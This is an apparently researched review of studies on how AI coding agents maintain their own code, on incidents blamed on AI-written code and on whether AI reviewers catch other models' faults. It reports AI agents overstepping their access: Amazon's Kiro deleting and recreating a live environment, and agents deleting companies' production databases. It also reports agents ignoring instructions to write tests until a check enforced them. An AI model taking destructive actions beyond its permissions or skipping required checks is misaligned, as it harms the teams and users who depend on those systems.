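When success also required every earlier test to pass, agents succeeded in 33.6% of cases on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own, widening the gap to 14.0 points. No combination kept more than 24% of its episodes fully working through all three changes.

Most of the harm came from failures that were already there when a run began. In 68% of the later runs on an agent's own code, at least one earlier test was failing before the agent started. Only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing. The agents were not told about the failures and could not see the tests, so this rate was bound to be low. But the old failures also made the new work harder. Judged on the new task alone, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often on these tasks than they did when working on the developers' code.

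In one example, the project reads files that list code changes, and the first task was to let it accept plain text as well. The developer wrapped the text so that the program could read it like an open file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead split the text into lines, which lost the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task asked for a similar feature in another part of the program. When the agent started from the developer's code, it wrapped the text and passed, but when it started from its own code, it reused its line splitting and failed again, which is the effect that k represents in the model.

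The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues found 619 such cases in which the earlier work had not already solved the new task. When every test counted, agents succeeded in 57.0% of these cases building on their own code and 54.3% building on the developers' code. The 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values) for the difference runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points. When only the new task counted, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a small harm remains possible.

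These results apply to a team that accepts work without testing it properly. At the second change, any inherited failure must come from the first task, which the agent failed in more than half of the episodes. A team with a test for that task would have sent the work back. Pan and colleagues therefore advise teams to keep the tests from every finished task and run them all after each change. That would raise r considerably for any fault that a test can detect.

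It would not help with faults that no test covers yet. In another project, a scheduling library, the first task was to make the code run on a newer version of Python. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task touched. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one, but the agent's code only happened to work, in Google's phrase. Later code relied on the developer's definitions, so 8 out of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

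### Programs that agents build from nothing

The projects in SWE-Maintain began with a design that people had chosen. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start with an empty folder and have to build on all their own earlier decisions. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, with three to eight stages per problem. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no memory of how it wrote that code. The specification describes only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal design.

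In one problem the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At first it only has to search Python files for exact text and simple patterns. Then it must handle JavaScript and C++, then recognise the structure of code, then make automatic corrections, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its first version will have to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

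The researchers measured how the code changed as well as whether it worked. Their main measure, structural erosion, captures the habit of cramming new logic into functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the separate routes through a function and is roughly one plus the number of places where the code makes a choice. Each function f has a "mass" that combines its complexity with its length in lines:

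mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 120 together. Erosion is 200 / 320, or about 0.63. If the programmer splits the large function into simple pieces, erosion falls to zero.

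A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In a problem about managing computing resources, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated nearly the same pair of instructions for each of seven options.

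People's code gets worse too, so Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements on 473 human-written Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the human projects. Popular human projects scored about the same as obscure ones.

The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in agents' code, but the steps differ. Each agent step adds a whole feature to a small, young program, while a human step is the gap between two randomly sampled points in the history of a project that may be enormous. A more telling comparison is that erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects with enough history to compare.

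Whether erosion does any harm is much less clear. An appendix to the paper gives a correlation of −0.018 between erosion and the share of tests passed at the next stage, where zero means no relationship. Erosion was slightly better at predicting the cost of the next stage, with a correlation of 0.167, but the length of the program predicted it much better, at 0.502. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, most likely because the agents had more code to extend.

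Agents passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states or shows, in 64.6% of stages at the start and 35.5% at the end. Some of that decline may come from harder tasks. Orlanski and colleagues did not repeat the later stages on clean code, so their results can't show how much of the decline came from harder tasks and how much from flaws in the agents' earlier code.

### Telling agents to write cleaner code

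An obvious remedy is to ask for better code, and Orlanski and colleagues tried this with two sets of instructions on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" set listed habits to avoid, such as giant functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

Both improved the code, sometimes by a lot. With the anti-slop instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But in general the code started out better and then deteriorated at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop instructions produced code that was cleaner at the end than at the beginning.

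GPT-5.5 also fully passed fewer stages with the anti-slop list (9.2%) than without any added instructions (14.8%). On average, the two sets of instructions raised the cost of a stage by 12.1%.

The experiment does not rule out other remedies. Both sets of instructions went to an agent that was also trying to add a feature. The experiment did not test using a separate agent only for cleanup, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did when cleaning up by hand became too much work.

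### What the low scores mean

Newer models have barely improved on the benchmark's strictest measure. The table shows results from November 2026 on *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research. Where a model appears more than once, the table gives its highest strict score.

| Model | All tests so far (strict) | New tests only (isolated) | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
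| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |

GPT-6 Astra fully passed 32 of the 196 stages and GPT-5.5 passed 29, a difference that could easily be luck. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports a much higher best score on single repairs, 97% as of 1 September 2026.

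The strict score is severe, however, because a program passes a stage only if it passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones. A single mistake at stage two therefore makes the program fail every later stage too until the agent repairs it, and the agent is never told that the test exists. An agent that gets each stage completely right 90% of the time and never repairs an old mistake would pass 90% of first stages but only 59% of fifth stages.

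GPT-6 Astra passed all the new tests in 62 stages, but in 30 of these it missed the strict standard because an earlier test was failing. The model may have broken code that used to work, or it may never have got that code right. Both count the same in the score, although only the first is a regression.

Unclear specifications may also limit the scores. Orlanski and colleagues withhold the tests and expect agents to work out unstated edge cases. In the code search problem, for instance, an example shows the required order of some results, but no rule states it. Real requests are also incomplete, and a good engineer fills in what is obvious, so this is a fair test unless several answers are reasonable and the tests accept only one.

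Benchmarks often contain such tests. OpenAI's *separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes an audit of a different coding benchmark. An automated process found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Common faults included tests that checked for unstated details and prompts that omitted requirements nobody could reasonably infer.

If 30% of the stages in SlopCodeBench contained one such test, even a perfect programmer's chance of a strict pass in a five-stage problem would fall from 70% at the first stage to 17% at the fifth, for an average of 39%. The true share of unfair stages is unknown and may be much lower. The researchers refined ambiguous tests during trial runs, and a final review confirmed that every problem was solvable in principle. Testing human programmers would be the best way to find the highest achievable score, but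 the researchers give no score for them.

A strict score of 16% is therefore weak evidence that agents cannot maintain their own programs. The isolated and core scores are more useful for comparing models, and both have risen since Claude Opus 4.5. Results on code quality are mixed. GPT-6 Astra's code is far less verbose than GPT-5.5's and slightly less verbose than the human average, but its erosion is higher.

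### Code that passes its tests and still causes trouble

SWE-Maintain suggests that agents' code is a sound basis for further work as long as it passes the earlier tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion from an experiment with older models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5), which date from 2025 and early 2026.

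The CodeThread method starts with a real problem from an existing benchmark. The researchers delete the contents of certain functions and ask an agent to rewrite them. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all existing tests and does not already solve the original problem. An agent then attempts that problem twice, once with the human version of the functions and once with the agent's version.

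Success rates were lower on the agent's version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on large changes to professional codebases. Some of the other figures are based on very few tasks. For example, Claude's gain of 6.2 points on one benchmark is a difference of one task out of 16. Adding up the published counts for all models and tasks gives an overall drop of about five points.

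That is outside the range Pan and colleagues found for code that passed its earlier tests, and several things could explain the difference.

One difference is that Patel and colleagues made the inherited code more likely to affect later work, by having agents rewrite functions that were central to the next problem. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones, and only 122 involved a file that an earlier change had touched. Its projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical change was 17 lines long. Many of CodeThread's tasks were larger, and the average drop was 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). SWE-Maintain excludes pure refactoring. The age of the models may also matter, although neither experiment tests this.

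Another explanation is that an agent's code can pass the same tests as a human's and still behave differently. Patel and colleagues looked for features of the agents' code that would predict failure on the next problem. The clearest sign in the inherited code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors; its complexity and length did not predict failure. For example, if a customer record has no postcode, the human function might stop with an error while the agent's function continues with a blank. Both versions pass because no existing test covers this case. When the agent had made a change of this kind, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high as when it had not.

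By that account, the two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. The agents' code in CodeThread had hidden differences in behaviour, much like the scheduling library whose names were defined in only some places. Ugly code was not the main problem in either experiment. Pan and colleagues found that the size and complexity of an agent's earlier changes did not predict when those changes would make the next task fail, and erosion in SlopCodeBench had almost no relationship with later test results.

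The explanation is incomplete, though. Patel and colleagues used an AI judge to examine 262 cases in which only the human version of the code led to success. The judge traced the failure to a difference in the agent's earlier code in 20.6% of cases and found no such link in 74.4%. Some of the failures without a link must be due to chance, because each agent had only one attempt. The safest reading is that passing every earlier test removes most of the harm when changes are small, and that nobody has yet shown the same for large changes.

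### Longer histories

Two other benchmarks, both using models from early 2026, test agents on more changes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the histories of seven well-known open-source projects into 98 "milestones", which change 27 files each on average. Agents work through 9 to 23 milestones in a row on the same code.

The score rises when an agent completes new features and falls when it breaks old ones. Agents scored more than 80% when they attempted each milestone separately on the developers' code. When they had to build on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

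The agents could still add features late in the sequence, but regressions accumulated faster than the agents could repair them. A single early error could cause tests to fail at many later milestones, so part of the drop comes from counting the same fault repeatedly. The agents were free to run tests here, and those that tested in moderation scored best. The worst results came from agents that kept editing the same files without testing them.

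*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from real project histories. Each task covered an average of 233 days and 71 sets of changes. One agent compared the current code with the final version's tests and wrote a short list of requirements. A second agent then changed the code, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions throughout in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

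Chen and colleagues did not let the programming agent run any tests. Few real teams would impose that restriction, so these rates are probably worse than the same models would achieve in practice. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that progress in AI may reduce the problem.

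### From a few changes to several years

The longest of these sequences is short by the standards of a working team.

| Experiment | Changes in a row | Who wrote the starting code | Newest models tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | 2 | People | Early 2026 |
| Pan and colleagues | 3 | People | Mid-2026 |
| Orlanski and colleagues | 3 to 8 | Nobody (empty folder) | Autumn 2026, on the leaderboard |
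| Deng and colleagues | 9 to 23 | People | Early 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 20 rounds | People | Early 2026 |

Lopopolo initially reported a rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, a team of seven would make about 6,000 in a year.

SWE-Maintain shows convincingly that old faults make new ones more likely, but its sequences are too short to show whether the number of faults will level off. If two teams start with no faults and make 100 changes a week, with p = 0.02 and r = 0.1 as before, but k is 0.0005 for the first team and 0.001 for the second, then after three weeks the first has 5.7 faults and the second has 6.0. That difference is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. After two years, the first team has 40 faults and the second has 208.

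These experiments don't measure how quickly faults would be repaired in practice. They have no users to report bugs and no alarms to go off. Only SWE-CI has a step for fixing old faults. In each round, its first agent reviews every failing test, including any that earlier rounds broke, and can add the repair to its list. In software factories, user reports, alarms and failing tests all reveal faults, so most of the experiments probably exaggerate how quickly faults would build up in a well-run factory. Records from live repositories include such repairs, but they have no matched run on clean code for comparison.

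Other omissions make the experiments easier than real maintenance. Most of the tasks are clearly described, and many of the programs are small. Chen and colleagues chose periods of project history in which the outside libraries a project depends on did not change, which removes one of the main reasons old software breaks. Over several years a team will also replace its model many times. A newer model might fix problems an older one left in the code, or it might misinterpret the older model's coding patterns. Pan and colleagues did not test such a handover, because each system continued only from its own changes.

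## What has happened to AI-written code in real projects

Public codebases keep a full history of changes, so researchers can check which of the flaws AI tools introduced were still there months later.

### Flaws that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) followed 302,579 AI-written commits (saved sets of edits) in 6,299 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Each commit carried a visible sign that one of five AI tools had written or helped write it, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting Claude as co-author.

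The researchers ran static analysis tools on the changed files as they stood before and after each commit. They attributed a warning to the AI only if it was new and fell on a line that the commit had changed. Then they ran the same tools on the latest version of the project and counted an issue as surviving if the same warning appeared with the same code around it.

Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3% were matters of style and structure, such as unused variables. Another 6.0% were errors that can make a program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, and those commits averaged more than 17 each.

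Some of the issues classed as style are more serious than the label suggests. The most common was overly broad error handling, with 41,374 cases. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a routine that loads a data file and silently continues if anything goes wrong. Differences in error handling were also the clearest warning sign in the experiment by Patel and colleagues.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained in the code. The ArchiveBox maintainers fixed theirs within hours. In a project called Firecrawl, Devin used a variable it had never defined, which crashes the program when it reaches that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In December 2024, Devin added a network request without a timeout to another project, and the problem was still there in the latest version that the researchers examined. The same omission once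 set off an alarm for Lopopolo's team at OpenAI.

Older issues were about as likely to survive as newer ones, with rates of 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If teams repaired a steady 10% of their flaws each week, as in the simple model of accumulating faults, fewer than 2% would remain after nine months. Teams may fix most flaws soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest. If so, the total would keep growing as long as teams kept adding code, though the number per line might not. The comparison is rough because the older and newer issues come from different tools and projects.

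The researchers emphasise that the number of surviving issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026. But AI-written commits multiplied from mid-2025, so the total would have risen even if each commit had been cleaner than the last. AI tools removed slightly more style and structure issues than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

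Liu and colleagues have no human baseline because, they explain, developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so nobody can assemble a reliable set of purely human commits from the same years. Without a baseline, the survival rate of 22.7% can't show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code, and they cite older work in which flaws in human code also lingered. But ordinary review and cleanup in these projects did leave about 105,000 flaws of known kinds in place, all of which a free tool could have detected. The survival rate is also approximate. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the issues were genuine and the survival label was right in about 85% of cases.

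### Duplicated logic

Static analysis often misses duplicated logic that is written differently each time, which is a more harmful kind of clutter. Suppose an online shop already has a function that calculates discounts, and an AI agent adding gift cards writes a second one with different code. If both contain the same error and someone later corrects only the first, the second stays wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents. They used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, so that functions with similar purposes get similar numbers even if the wording differs. They left out functions that someone had merely moved or renamed. Each pull request P then got a score based on its single closest match:

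redundancy(P) = highest similarity between any new function in P and any existing function

Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15, both far below 1, which means a perfect match. Part of the difference could come from size, because a pull request with twenty new functions has more chances of a close match than one with two.

Huang and colleagues add that reviewers didn't seem to mind the duplication. Across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust than comments on people's work. The researchers infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. But they measured emotion, and a reviewer can object in a neutral tone, for example by writing "this repeats an existing function, please reuse it." They also didn't check whether reviewers commented on the duplicates found in crewAI. Reviewers may well be letting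 duplicates through, but this experiment doesn't show that they are.

### A short burst of speed

Clutter matters to a team mainly if it slows later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file.

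The study compares changes in projects that adopted Cursor with changes in similar projects over the same months, and counts only the difference as an effect of Cursor. By this measure, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. A further statistical model linked these increases to slower work later on.

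This is the best field evidence for the claim that AI-written code makes later changes take more work, because the study has a comparison group and follows the same projects over time. The researchers matched projects on their previous six months of activity, but matching can't account for a team's plans. A team may have installed the tool because it was about to start a period of intense work, which would produce a burst of code followed by a lull with or without AI.

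The result seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, where complicated code had almost no relationship with later test results, but the two measure different things. SlopCodeBench tested whether an agent got its next change right. The Cursor projects still depended on people to supervise the work, and people take longer to understand complicated code. A team that stopped reading its code might avoid that delay.

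### How much upkeep agents' files need

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that teams repaired AI-written code less often than human-written code, the opposite of what we would expect if AI-written code were accumulating problems. The study compared 508 files that agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 projects during the same period, and followed each for at least six months.

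In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human-written files. The gap then narrowed, and over the whole period the agents' files received only 9% fewer. The kind of work differed more than the number of commits. An automatic classifier counted fewer bug fixes to the agents' files than to the human-written ones (181 against 284), but more new features (336 against 256).

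Fewer fixes could mean fewer bugs, but Sawada and colleagues offer two other explanations. Developers may avoid changing code they find hard to understand, or the files may be used so little that nobody notices their bugs. The researchers also didn't match the files by purpose. If people wrote the payment system themselves and gave agents the help pages, the agents' files would need fewer fixes regardless of their quality.

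Judging by the account names, people made 83% of the later commits to the agents' files. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about agents' code that people maintain, but it offers little evidence about code that only agents maintain.

### Two engineers and their factory

*Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) gives figures from Twill, a company where two engineers run a software factory in which AI agents write most of the code and automatic checks determine what is merged. Between April and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests grew 24-fold. The share that added features fell from 66% to 16%, while the share that added safeguards, such as tests and automatic rules, rose from 12% to 36%.

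Features made up a smaller share of pull requests in September than in April, but their number rose. For every 100 pull requests in April there were about 2,400 in September, so feature changes rose from 66 to roughly 380 and safeguards from 12 to more than 860. Cate adds that September's features were also bigger. The safeguard figure depends on the sorting method, since a simpler one based on pull request titles put safeguards at 22% of September's pull requests instead of 36%.

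Cate judges reliability mainly by hotfixes, which are repairs so urgent that the team ships an extra release the same day. There were about ten in August, around half of them in launch week, and one in September. There had already been one in October by the 6th, after a large change that Cate had expected to need attention. Some of the improvement must come from the launch being over, and Cate credits the safeguards with only part of it. The figures also include only faults that someone has noticed, so a fault that takes a year to appear would not be in them.

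The safeguards took several attempts. From the first day, the agents' instructions required tests for every change, but agents didn't reliably comply until an automatic check blocked changes without them. The check didn't ensure that the tests were good, so the team now tells agents to use mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. The extra checks also slow changes down. The median pull request stayed open for 1.2 hours in August and 3.5 hours in September, partly because more changes affected the database, and those get more human review. Cate expects the system would need rethinking with even one or two more developers.

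Twill's record is at least one case in which a rising volume of agent-written code did not quickly overwhelm a small team. It covers six months at one company and is reported by the person running the system.

### Outages that people blamed on AI

Outages are failures that outsiders can see, and companies often publish their causes. Amazon has had two disputed cases.

In December 2025 a tool that helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending stopped working in one region. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by The Standard, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was user error, specifically wrongly set access permissions, "not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It now requires a second person to review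 access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible, because Amazon denied that Kiro was to blame but did not deny that Kiro made the change. Either way, the danger was an agent with too much access, which is a separate problem from faults building up in code that nobody reads.

In the second case, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts press reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months. Someone reportedly deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, reportedly wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for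 changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the company attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty code deployment, which does not establish how the code was written.

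"AI-assisted" is broader than "AI-written", so both the deleted phrase and the public denial could be accurate. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has an obvious interest in the narrower reading. Even so, there is public evidence of only one incident involving bad AI advice, and neither case shows that AI-written code brought down a service.

Woodruff (2026), a critic of unread code, warns in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that teams are shipping code faster than they can review it, but concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code. He cites two agents that deleted companies' live databases, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026, but those are cases of agents with too much access.

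Companies' private experience may be different. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code. Most outages are too small for anyone to publish an investigation, so the figure could be right even though no famous case exists. But it is a share of organisations, so a company where AI code caused one of fifty outages counts the same as a company where it caused all fifty.

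### Microsoft's dormant bug

Microsoft's email service and many related products failed for nearly 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The fault dated from a July update to the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic on to the services behind them (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update made parts of the system compete for the same internal lock, so work queued up and exhausted the server. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

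The bug caused no trouble for more than three months. Then, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), North America reached its busiest hours when maintenance had reduced the number of available servers and traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the bug. As each server froze, the system sent its traffic to the next one, which froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

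Microsoft could not roll back the change because its usual methods for doing so work only on recent changes, and this one was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. Releasing the original update in stages had not helped either, because it ran worldwide without trouble until the conditions changed.

Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that the company insisted AI had not caused the failure. If so, a large and experienced engineering organisation left a serious fault in a critical system for three months with no AI agents involved. The fair question is therefore whether unread code has more such faults, or worse ones. The outage also shows the risk of relying on tests and rollback instead of reading the code, since both failed here.

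Other outages that month were indirectly linked to AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the banks and the US National Security Agency traced failures to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes IT teams rushing to fix such flaws and some of the patches causing failures. In these cases AI increased the number of urgent changes, whether people or AI wrote them.

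### Why it is hard to assign blame

Researchers first have to work out which code AI wrote, and each group used a different sign.

| Source | When AI wrote the code | How the source identifies AI's work | Comparison with human work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | Adoption from January 2024 to March 2025 | A Cursor settings file in the project | Matched projects without the file |
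| Huang and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | Pull requests from agents | Pull requests from people |
| Sawada and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | The account name on the commit | Files from the same projects |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to March 2026, mostly since mid-2025 | Account names, email addresses and co-author lines | None |
| Cate | April to September 2026 | The team's own knowledge | None |

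Every sign used to identify AI-written code in public records misses some of it. A developer can paste in an agent's code and commit it under their own name, and Sawada and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's Codex because its commits don't carry its name. Unlabelled AI code is then counted as human, which makes any difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose AI-written changes need a fix 12% of the time and human-written ones 8%. If half of the changes counted as human are AI-written, that group's rate becomes 10%, and the measured gap shrinks from four points to two. The AI group contains errors too, because many commits with an AI label include human edits.

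The number of outages is a poor measure of code quality when the number of changes is rising. A company that makes 1,000 changes a month and has an outage for every 500 will have two outages a month. If AI agents raise its output to 5,000 changes a month and halve the risk of each, it will have five. The service then fails more often even though each change is safer, so both sides of the dispute could cite the same records.

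A harder problem is that studying how code ages over three years requires three-year-old code, and the models that wrote it will be obsolete. Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, and the last projects in the sample adopted the tool a month later. He et al. found much the same results for projects that adopted it before and after that switch, but the lasting rise in complexity may still not apply to the agents of late 2026. The reassuring result on upkeep is almost as dated.

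*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment that avoids several of these difficulties. The researchers intend to take repairs that people made before 2021, when the code was almost certainly human-written, and have agents redo them from the same starting point. They will then use static analysis to compare the two versions, including how the differences develop from one release to the next. They have not yet published any results. The agents may have seen the original repairs in their training data, which would make them look more capable than they are. No users will depend on the agents' versions, so the experiment can't show which version would have caused more outages.

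## Whether one AI can catch another's mistakes

If no person reads a code change, only tests and an AI reviewer can stop a bad one before release. The third step of the argument against unread code is that the reviewer will miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the change, because both learned from similar material. Researchers have begun to measure how far this is true.

### The arithmetic of a shared miss

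Suppose two checks look for the same fault. The first misses it with probability m1 and the second with probability m2. The chance that both miss it is

m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The first term alone gives the answer if the two checks' misses are unrelated, and the second corrects for overlap. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if knowing which faults one check misses doesn't help predict which the other misses, and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, since a yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

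When each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1% + 9%·ρ. Of 1,000 faults, 10 get past both reviewers if their misses are independent, 55 if ρ is 0.5, and 100 if ρ is 1, when the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. A weaker second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 20% of faults but its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, only 20 faults get past both.

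Overlap between the faults that two checks miss matters most when both checks are good. If each check misses half of all faults, 25% escape both when the misses are independent and 37.5% when their correlation (ρ) is 0.5, which is 1.5 times as many. If each misses 10%, the same correlation raises the share that escapes from 1% to 5.5%, which is 5.5 times as many.

Two reviewers can have a positive ρ without thinking alike, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose half the faults are too obvious for anyone to miss, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. Each then misses 10% of all faults, and both miss the same 2%. That is double the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all faults, and it gives a ρ of 0.11.

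### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works well only if the teams make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on 27 programs that people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

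*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It kept the original specification, the entry test of 200 cases and the final trial on a million random inputs. Agents from several developers, writing in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in the million, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures had been independent.

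One geometry mistake caused much of the overlap. Part of the program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Several different agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But about 32% of the groups failed, each on about 416 inputs on average and never more than 419. This suggests that voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a group but not the mistake that several programs shared. All the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test ran without failure, so choosing the best agent would have worked better than voting.

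In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a broader test of twelve models on 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On the average problem, 65.9% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to 71.8% for edge cases such as the largest input a problem allows. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

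It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both findings could be right, because the earlier one comes largely from multiple-choice questions and counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer.

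Two AI models may share more mistakes than two people would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models are old, though, and the human range comes from separate research, so the difference could be smaller.

### How much gets past an AI reviewer

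Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three recent Claude models as reviewers of 90 patches (small sets of edits) that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later recheck. The models could read the codebase and run their own tests. They accepted 45 to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6 to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and how much effort the researchers told it to spend.

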